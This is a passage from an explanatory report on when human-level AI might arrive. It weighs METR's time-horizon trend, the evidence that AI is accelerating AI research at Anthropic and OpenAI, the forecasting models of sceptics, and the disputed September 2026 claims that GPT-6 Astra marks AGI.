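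There is also some doubt about how widely the gains apply. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, but those three mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers.

### Measuring AI by the length of tasks

To predict a date, forecasters need a measure of ability that they can extrapolate. Many have used the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task.

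METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do self-contained tasks that a computer can score. For most tasks, it uses the average time of the successful attempts as the task's length. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

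P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50 percent time horizon, and β determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. For a task of length h, the chance is 1/(1 + 1), or one half. For an 80 percent chance, (t/h)^β has to equal 0.25. If β were 1, the 80 percent horizon would be a quarter of the 50 percent horizon.

An agent's two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. The agent usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would. Its chance of success is about even across two-hour tasks as a whole, but varies from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, so a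 two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Someone who knew the project well might need much less time.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about 50 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The two horizons alone imply a similar rate of about five doublings in twenty months, or one every four months.

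The doubling time has been getting shorter. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The latest figure is equivalent to a doubling time of about 110 days.

### Extrapolating to a year of work

A full-time working year is about 2,000 hours. To get there from 27 hours, the horizon has to grow by a factor of 2,000 ÷ 27, or about 74, which is about 6.2 doublings (log₂ 74). These take about 22 months at 3.6 months per doubling, or about 43 months at the older rate of seven months. The table shows how the date changes with other assumptions.

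| Assumptions | Months from November 2026 | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 27 hours now, doubling every 3.6 months | 22 | October 2028 |
| 27 hours now, doubling every 7 months | 43 | July 2030 |
| True horizon 2.3 times longer, doubling every 3.6 months | 18 | May 2028 |
| True horizon 2.3 times shorter, doubling every 3.6 months | 27 | February 2029 |
| First doubling takes 3.6 months, each later one 10% less than the last | 17 | April 2028 |
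| 80% success required, with that horizon now a quarter of 27 hours | 30 | May 2029 |

The convenient target of a working year may be the wrong one. Lifland and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that it was unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years of work to one in spring 2026. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone brought the target more than six months closer.

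Forecasters also disagree about whether the doublings will keep getting shorter. If each took 10 percent less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, the horizon would become infinite after 36 months, in late 2029, meaning AI could do tasks of any length that people can do. METR tested a curve of this general kind on models released up to March 2025 and found that a plain exponential fitted much better. The later speed-up makes the question harder to settle, because a few shorter doublings could mean either that doublings will keep getting shorter or that growth has moved from one steady rate to a faster one.

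METR has also changed its tasks. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, as METR (2026) noted in a February progress report, so they became less informative as AI systems learned to do nearly all of them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that the best estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. There were few long tasks, and for many of those METR had guessed how long a person would take. In May 2026 METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks.

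METR could measure a horizon of 27 hours only by adding longer tasks, so the comparison with 50 minutes in March 2025 uses two different sets of tasks. If the new tasks are easier for AI than their length suggests, part of the apparent growth comes from the change of tasks, though this would affect the date less than one might expect. In a pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size is about 1.2 doublings, which would move the date by a little over four months at the current pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could have distorted the doubling time.

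Tasks don't get harder at a steady rate as they get longer. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that multiplying a task's length by ten always makes it harder by the same amount. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, so extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the earlier growth in horizons was therefore easier than it looked. But the best systems had already passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so this can't explain the growth since then.

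The trend is still steep despite all this, but what it measures is much less certain. METR's tasks come mainly from software work, and time horizons in other fields can be far shorter. In January, METR (2026) estimated that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Extending a trend assumes that whatever produced it will continue at the same pace. If AI does more of the research that improves AI, progress could instead accelerate, with each better system helping to build the next one sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best public evidence that this has begun. METR found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though this finding applies to well-specified tasks.

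Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR reached this estimate. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

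Different choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

A line through such a small number of models can also hide a jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and proposed that Anthropic made a large one-time gain with Claude Mythos, a model it introduced in spring 2026, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A jump could come from something as ordinary as a bigger model. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noted that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that it was about five times larger, and thought AI-assisted research a less likely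 explanation for the faster progress. METR's later data fit a jump alone poorly, because Anthropic's unreleased models kept improving quickly after Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could still reasonably have believed in a jump with no lasting acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI builds better AI.)

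### What a doubling implies about researchers

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress in effective compute comes partly from more computation and partly from better software, and AI has so far mainly affected the software. If computation adds c to progress each year and software adds s, then doubling total progress while c stays the same requires software to add c + 2s, which is 2 + c/s times as much as before. Software progress would have to be 2.5 times as fast if computation used to contribute half as much as software, and 3 times as fast if they contributed equally. Because the speed-up is uncertain, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

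Better software in turn needs both labour and computation for experiments. In a simple economic model that gives the two equal weight, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of experiment computation. With computation fixed, making discoveries two to three times faster requires four to nine times as much effective labour. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace requires still more labour. Cotra roughly estimates that it would take ten times as much, equivalent to each researcher doing ten days' work every day.

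The tenfold figure depends heavily on the weights. If labour had an exponent of 0.7, instead of the 0.5 it has under equal weights, making discoveries 2.5 times faster would require about 3.7 times the labour instead of 6.25 times. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold uplift, close to the calculated figure. These reports are weak support because people have often misjudged how much AI helps them.

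METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a trial in which experienced software developers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. AI has improved a great deal since then, and a later METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought that range was too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), participants reported a median speed-up of three times but said the value of their work had risen only 1.4 to 2 times. Speed-up can overstate the gain in value when people use AI for tasks that would otherwise not have been worth doing.

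Anthropic's staff gave a higher figure in an April 2026 survey, estimating on average that AI made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this to mean that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. It considers that very unlikely. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

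Counting lines of code doesn't rely on people's opinions, but it measures only part of the job. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they once had, though the company said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. METR (2026) calculated the effect on researchers' total output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. If researchers used to spend half their time on code and the rest of their work didn't speed up, their output would rise by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The true figure would be lower if the new code were longer or worse, and higher if AI also helped with the other half of the work.

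### The evidence that outsiders can't see

METR had evidence beyond surveys and benchmark scores, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers go faster. The missing material includes the reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the current acceleration and the analysis of what might slow it down. METR reported no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, but readers can't check its reasoning.

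Anthropic's public statements about how much AI speeds up its research were more cautious than its private ones, even though a company about to sell shares to the public might want to appear to be progressing quickly. In a document published in August, it said that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

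OpenAI has published more data about its own researchers, which suggest a more uneven picture. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) said the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also said that overall progress probably wouldn't rise as fast as the amount of code and the number of experiments. In November, Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported newer figures from the company. Agents completed 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours without help, but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues from such data that benchmark extrapolations greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. Anthropic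 could be well ahead of OpenAI, but it has not released comparable data.

### From a speed-up to a date

The AI Futures Project does the most detailed work on converting such evidence into dates. Its model simulates how AI progress and research automation affect each other. The model originally used METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues added two alternatives, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers). They preferred uplift because they had a clearer idea of what level of uplift would correspond to an Automated Coder.

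The simplest version of the uplift method uses three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift was 2, that an Automated Coder would require an uplift of 20, and that the uplift minus 1 would double every five months. (An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so subtracting 1 leaves only the gain from AI.) The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

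The forecast depends heavily on how accurate the self-reports are. If the uplift in August 2026 was really 1.2, the gain has to grow from 0.2 to 19, and the forecast date becomes May 2029. If the uplift was 4, as Anthropic's staff reported, the date is September 2027. Exaggeration affects the estimated growth rate less, because people who always exaggerate by the same proportion still show roughly the right trend. But the exaggeration may have grown along with enthusiasm for AI. The surveys, after a correction for Mythos, suggested a doubling time of about three and a half months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly because other researchers he respects thought the gain was growing more slowly.

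After METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. They also used several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive.

| Method | How it works | Date for an SAR | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Extends AI's recent progress in research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Research taste is hard to measure |
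| Labour uplift | Extends the speed-up that staff report along an exponential curve | Mid-2028 | Staff may exaggerate |
| Automation levels | Extends Anthropic's figures for how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 | The company classifies its own tasks |
| Uplift per index point | Extends the growing effect of each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 | The date depends on whether earlier self-reports are right |
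| Tom Davidson's simple model | Assumes that software improvements alone can sustain runaway progress | Some time in 2027 | That assumption may be false |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Keeps only simulated futures that match METR's estimate | Median February 2027 | Few simulations match |

The two research-taste dates differ because only one of them allows for uncertainty in the method's inputs. Both dates depend on the accuracy of the method's starting point, and AI has done poorly on at least one task that requires research taste. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

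In its filtered model, the AI Futures Project runs many simulations with different assumptions and keeps those in which AI is speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. The median arrival date for an SAR in those simulations is February 2027. If the simulations must also show a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates become later, because the acceleration between May and November is then slower than in most of the runs that pass the first test alone.

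February 2027 is the earliest date in the table and probably the least secure, because it comes from a small and unusual part of a model that mostly predicted a smaller speed-up by November. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's error but reached no firm conclusion. Their own forecast of an SAR in 2027 doesn't depend on the filtered model being right, since most of the simpler methods also give 2027, and several leave out any further acceleration from automation.

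The agreement between the methods is weaker support than six separate results would be, because the methods draw on overlapping evidence from one company, including its staff's opinions and METR's estimate of its pace. A single mistake could therefore affect several dates at once. If the total speed-up was only 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, and AI caused 80 percent of that gain, AI's contribution would be about 1.24 times. That is within the 1.15 to 1.3 range Greenblatt had expected for 2026 before the assessment came out.

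## Why do others expect it to take longer?

People who expect AGI later mostly accept that AI is improving very quickly at programming and mathematics. They doubt that the improvement extends to most other work, or that companies can sustain it for long. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) makes the most detailed case. It gives even odds that AI will be able to do all remote work within about twenty years, and a 30 percent chance within ten.

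### Tidy tests and messy jobs

A computer can check a proof or a program, but few jobs consist of work that can be checked this way. BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, points out that in an ordinary job colleagues may give conflicting feedback, and there may be several right ways to do something. Reinforcement learning works best when success is clear, so developers can raise benchmark scores a lot without getting much closer to an AI that could do such a job. Erdil adds that no benchmark measures how close AI is to automating remote work. Anyone who extrapolates from test scores therefore has to guess how capable an AI would need to be to do that work.

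In an essay for Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel described spending over a hundred hours building tools from language models to help produce his show. He rated the models five out of ten at simple jobs such as tidying a transcript, and doubted that cautious managers were the main reason large companies had changed so little. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he wrote that models were becoming more impressive as fast as people who expect AGI soon had predicted, but more useful only at the slower rate predicted by people who expect it later. He also cited the researcher Beren Millidge, who thought that billions of dollars' worth of training data explained part of the rise in test scores.

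One version of this argument has become hard to defend, because AI now solves problems that nobody had solved, as well as exam questions with known answers. A commenter made it in 2025 on an article by AISafety.info, a site that introduces readers to AI risk, writing that treating exam results as a sign of human-level intelligence was like calling the chess computer Deep Blue an AGI. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. In autumn 2026 one took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar reward.

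Mathematics is about the easiest kind of work to check, so these results are weak evidence of how AI will do at messy jobs. Even within mathematics, the philosopher Toby Ord sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI research needs less of that ability than mathematics does. AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes training more efficient or a model more capable, and they can measure both. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away, but partly because of this reasoning, he now expects it by 2030. He has kept much of his older argument, though. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) concedes that AI is still worse than people at almost everything and can't be his video editor.

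One of his critics, Cindy Wu, objected that someone must first define progress in a way that a model can't game, and that this is most of the work of making AGI. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how fast it masters a new video game. Wu's point has some support, though, since METR's staff found no use for any of the evaluations that AI systems designed for them.

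Even if AI takes over AI research, it may not quickly become good at everything else. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's study of Anthropic covered only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines have always doubted the next step, from an SAR to AI that outdoes experts in every field, because an AI would need data from those fields that it can't generate inside a computer. Mowshowitz expects the step to be quick, since an SAR could build its own successors. Nobody has an SAR to test this with, so the events of 2026 haven't made the objection much stronger or weaker.

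### What current methods may lack

Human employees get better at a job by doing it. A language model can pick up a user's preferences during a session, but it loses most of what it has learned when the session ends. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. In December 2025 he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years. He noted that AI companies were paying to train models on particular tools, such as web browsers and spreadsheets. He took this as a sign that AGI was not imminent, because the companies would have little reason to pay for such training if models could soon learn these tools on their own.

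Other critics think the models generalise badly, meaning they do much worse on problems unlike those they trained on. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". Sutton objects that language models learn to imitate people rather than learning from the results of their own actions. LeCun calls language models a dead end, and left Meta to build "world models", which would predict how the physical world behaves, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). Chollet said in 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated the remark, although Chollet had by then shortened his timeline.

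AAAI (2025), a scientific society for AI researchers, surveyed 475 people, two-thirds of them academics. TechSpot reported that 76 percent thought adding computing power and data to current models was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, the figure sceptics quote most often. According to The Decoder, the society's expert panel identified weaknesses in existing systems, including long-term planning, continual learning and memory for past events.

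The 76 percent figure is weak evidence for a late date, because the question wasn't about timing. Someone who thought AGI needed one new idea, and expected it within a year, would have given the same answer as someone who expected AGI in 2100. Respondents could also choose which topics to answer questions on. Only 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 percent answered those on robotics, so the people who answered about AGI may not represent all 475. They answered when reasoning models were only months old, and some may now regard large-scale reinforcement learning as one of the missing ideas.

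Chollet's organisation has produced the best test of the claim about generalisation. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts an AI in unfamiliar environments without instructions, so the AI has to work out the goal and the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's model, Astra, scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up, which lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The run cost $26,000. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Astra scored 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next, and used fewer actions than the median person. In spring 2025, the leading systems were still well below the human average on the previous version of the test.

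In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model a genuine advance. He also felt vindicated, because Astra writes out symbolic descriptions of each environment, which he had long argued AI would need to do. He still expected it to struggle with open-ended tasks in the real world. Astra's performance in these environments makes it much harder to argue that systems descended from language models can't cope with novelty. It is weaker evidence about learning on the job, because the environments were small and a human employee keeps learning for years.

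Two replies to Patel's 2025 essay anticipated much of the later debate. In a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Greenblatt argued that AI differs from people in degree rather than in kind, because it needs more examples to learn something and is worse at judging whether it has done well. He said AI was improving at both, and guessed that it would automate AI research before it could learn as efficiently as a person. One of AI 2027's authors argued that automated coders would speed up research so much that AI would learn on the job years sooner than Patel's estimate of around 2032. Patel's new forecast rests on similar reasoning. He says automated researchers may soon find out how to make AI learn as an employee does, but he hasn't said that it can do so now.

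Lambert (2026), an AI researcher, rejects that last step in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. He expects models to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering behind large training runs. This would make experiments far easier, but he doesn't think it would make the models "dramatically different in nature". Patel offers the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as a counterexample. He cites an argument that researchers could have invented it two years earlier by combining ideas already in circulation, which is the kind of work AI does well. But the example relies heavily on hindsight, since many capable people knew the same ideas and still took two more years to combine them.

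Karpathy forecasts a decade partly because his target is demanding. Willison quotes him explaining that he uses "agent" to mean something like an employee or intern you would hire. Eleven months later, OpenAI announced its automated research intern, though only for well-defined tasks.

### Growth that has to slow down

Forecasters on both sides accept that training computation can't keep growing at its present rate for long. Patel wrote in 2025 that this growth can't continue after this decade because of limits on chips, electricity and the share of national income that can go to training. BlueDot estimates that by about 2030 a single cluster of computers could cost $1 trillion, which is probably close to the most the US economy could sustain.

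This argument supports a wide range of dates more than a late one, because the years of fast growth come first. Patel summed it up in 2025 as "this decade or bust", by which he meant that the chance per year would be lower afterwards, not zero. Companies have not reached the limit yet, so events in 2026 did not test the argument.

Erdil expects money to become a constraint sooner. He starts from American wages for jobs that people can do from home, about $7.4 trillion a year. Multiplying by four to cover the world gives about $30 trillion, which he cuts to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs. He then asks when the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would reach that level. Nvidia was taking in roughly $160 billion a year in early 2025, so its revenue would have to double about seven times. The date depends on how quickly growth slows:

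| Nvidia's revenue growth | Years needed from early 2025 | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 7 | 2032 |
| First doubling takes a year, then growth rate falls 10% per doubling | 10 | 2035 |
| The same, falling 20% per doubling | 15 | 2040 |
| The same, falling 30% per doubling | 26 | 2051 |
| Adds $80 billion every year | 250 | 2270s |

Erdil thought the most plausible fall was about 30 percent per doubling. A 10 percent fall adds only about three years, so his case depends on a substantial slowdown, although he wrote that any slowdown at all would lead to a multi-decade forecast. His main precedent is the internet. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, and after the crash it grew at about a tenth of that rate. Adjusted for inflation, it has doubled at most twice since 2000.

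AI companies' revenue has since come in above most forecasts, and Anthropic's was still growing about tenfold a year in April 2026. That weakens the claim that a slowdown was already under way, but it does little to weaken the internet precedent. Internet revenue also grew extremely fast for ten years before it slowed, and a young company can grow tenfold far more easily than a whole industry.

If AI did the research, better software might get around these limits even if the number of chips hardly changed. Erdil objects that researchers need a lot of computation to test ideas, and that many of the most important ideas only work at large scale. In 2025 he estimated a 10 percent chance that, within the following decade, AI's algorithms would improve ten times as fast as before for at least a few months while the number of chips no more than doubled.

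Erdil has since shortened his forecast. Patel (2026) interviewed him and Kokotajlo that November in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil, by then a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave 2040 as his median for full automation, about five years earlier than his 2025 essay implied. He put the chance of a runaway improvement in software within three years at 10 to 20 percent, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. Patel found that the two agreed on much more than he had expected.

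Tadepalli has changed his mind in the other direction. He first wrote an explanation of METR's report that largely endorsed it, then came to think that computing power explained more of Anthropic's speed-up than METR had allowed. METR ruled out a large role for computation used in training, but not in experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In one model Tadepalli uses, doubling experiment computation relative to its trend makes progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helps no more than before. If chips did produce much of the speed-up, it will fade when the supply of chips grows more slowly.

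Tadepalli also doubts what Anthropic's staff say about their own productivity. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, he calculates, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own staff about a similar choice, the median researcher was willing to give up 40 percent of the team's headcount to have the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this to a speed-up of about 1.3 times. The comparison probably understates the total effect of AI, because GPT-5.2 was already useful for research. Even so, 1.3 is so far below seven that the self-reports need more checking before anyone uses them to predict when AGI will arrive.

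### Robots, costs and customers

LeCun told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that language had proved easy for machines and the physical world hard. According to 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said nobody had yet built a car that could drive itself anywhere, though teenagers learn to drive with a few hours' practice. Driverless taxis operate only in some cities, whereas a person who can drive there can drive almost anywhere.

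In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make a computer play checkers like an expert than to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He suggested that movement had been evolving for far longer than abstract reasoning, so engineers had more to reproduce. The argument has held up well, but it applies mainly to HLMI, which includes physical work, and hardly at all to the kinds of AGI that company leaders forecast. Erdil himself expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027.

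Erdil also applies Moravec's idea to the amount of computation that office work needs. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and perhaps a thousand times faster at translation. At the online research that OpenAI's Deep Research agent does, he estimated they are less than ten times faster. So he expects that when AI can first do the hardest remote jobs, it will need at least as much computation as the human brains that do them now.

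This gives him a second argument for twenty years. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, eight billion brains perform nearly 10^25, about 2,000 times as many as all of Nvidia's data-centre chips could at the end of 2024. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, $10 trillion a year would buy about 10^26 operations a second by 2045, which is more than enough. The figure for the brain is very uncertain. The calculation also estimates when AI could do as much work as humanity, which is a more demanding target than most definitions of AGI. One system that could do any remote job might exist long before anyone could afford to run billions of copies. Cost could also delay TED-AI, however, because its test limits the computing power.

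Erdil also found that AI revenue was only about $10,000 a year per high-end chip, close to the world's average output per person. The figure had not risen since ChatGPT came out, even though the models had improved greatly. Anthropic is very unlikely to have increased its number of chips tenfold in a year, so its revenue per chip has probably risen since he wrote.

AI's effects on the wider economy remain small. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement of American workers in August 2026, though employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. AI revenue of $200 billion a year would be only about 0.2 percent of world output, so GDP figures are unlikely to show much effect yet.

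Forecasters disagree about whether AI's small economic effects are evidence of its limits. If companies are merely slow to adopt AI, the effects are no evidence about what it can do. Patel argued in 2025 that they are evidence, because firms hire capable people quickly and would do the same with capable AI. He estimated that if AI stopped improving, companies would automate less than a quarter of white-collar employment. He thinks the effects are small largely because AI can't learn on the job. People who expect AGI soon can accept this, since they think most of the impact will come only when AI can do whole jobs.

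### The record of earlier predictions

AI researchers have often promised too much. In 1965, Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The AAAI report describes several "winters", periods of disappointment after the field failed to deliver, and says that researchers learned from them to avoid speculating about the future.

A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance that something will happen when it has never happened before. If it has not happened in n trials, the chance that it will happen at least once in the next k is k/(n + k + 1). AI became a research field in 1956, so there have been 70 years without AGI. Counting each year as a trial gives a chance of 4/75, or about 5 percent, by the end of 2030, and 24/95, or about 25 percent, by the end of 2050.

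Researchers try much more in some years than in others, so it may be better to count each tenfold increase in training computation as a trial, rather than each year. There have been about twenty such increases since the first neural networks of the late 1950s, and fourfold annual growth would add 2.4 more by the end of 2030. The chance of AGI by then would be 2.4/23.4, or about 10 percent. This estimate and the one based on years are starting points that ignore what is known about current AI. They are low enough that a forecaster who gives AGI a 50 percent chance by 2030 needs strong evidence, though the evidence from 2026 is much stronger than what Simon had.

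Predictions of what AI won't be able to do have a poor record too. Epoch AI notes that Frey and Osborne, two Oxford academics, assumed in 2013 that programmers would have to plan explicitly for every contingency before a computer could take over a job. Systems that learn from data proved this wrong within a decade. AI also solved a Millennium Prize problem about 28 years before the median date that researchers gave in December 2024. Cautious forecasts have therefore done badly in mathematics, but they have done better for whole jobs, where AI still can't replace Patel's video editor.

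## How would anyone know that human-level AGI has arrived?

To check a forecast of AGI, people must first decide whether AGI exists. This became a practical problem in September 2026, when the president of OpenAI suggested that AGI had arrived and the head of Nvidia said outright that it had, but the organisation behind their most impressive test result would not say so. A month later, Hassabis said that AGI was two to three years away, a forecast that was already wrong if AGI had arrived by September and still open if it had not.

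### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that AGI was a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

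Jensen Huang was less guarded, and wrote a few days later that "AGI has arrived". He had already told a podcast in March 2026 that he thought we had achieved AGI, according to *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu. Huang has a commercial interest in the claim. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more on the way.

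Brockman's claim is harder to test than Huang's. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, points out that announcing an era is different from saying that Astra had passed an OpenAI test for AGI. People usually decide only long afterwards when an era began, and Brockman himself expected that in a couple of years people would date AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model.

Outside experts were doubtful. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, confidently predicting that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. One such example would refute the claim that Astra matches every human ability, but not the weaker claim that it can do most paid work. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney said that no definition of AGI was stable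 enough to judge Astra against. If she is right, nobody can show that AGI has arrived or that it hasn't.

### What Astra's scores measured

Astra's best-known result was its score of 99.9 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, against 62.7 percent in the standard set-up. The higher score came with OpenAI's own software, which preserves the model's reasoning and also compresses long conversations so that Astra can keep using them. ARC Prize ran both versions with Astra doing different amounts of reasoning:

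| Reasoning effort | Score, standard set-up | Score, OpenAI's set-up | Cost, standard set-up | Cost, OpenAI's set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With OpenAI's software, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, notes that Astra with its reasoning turned off then beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard set-up by 34 points. ("Harness" is the usual word for the software around a model.)

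ARC Prize uses the standard set-up to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the puzzles that way. OpenAI replies that its own settings are closer to how people use its models and were not designed for this test. OpenAI's set-up seems fairer for judging whether an AI can do something at all, since people don't forget their reasoning after every move and customers use the whole system.

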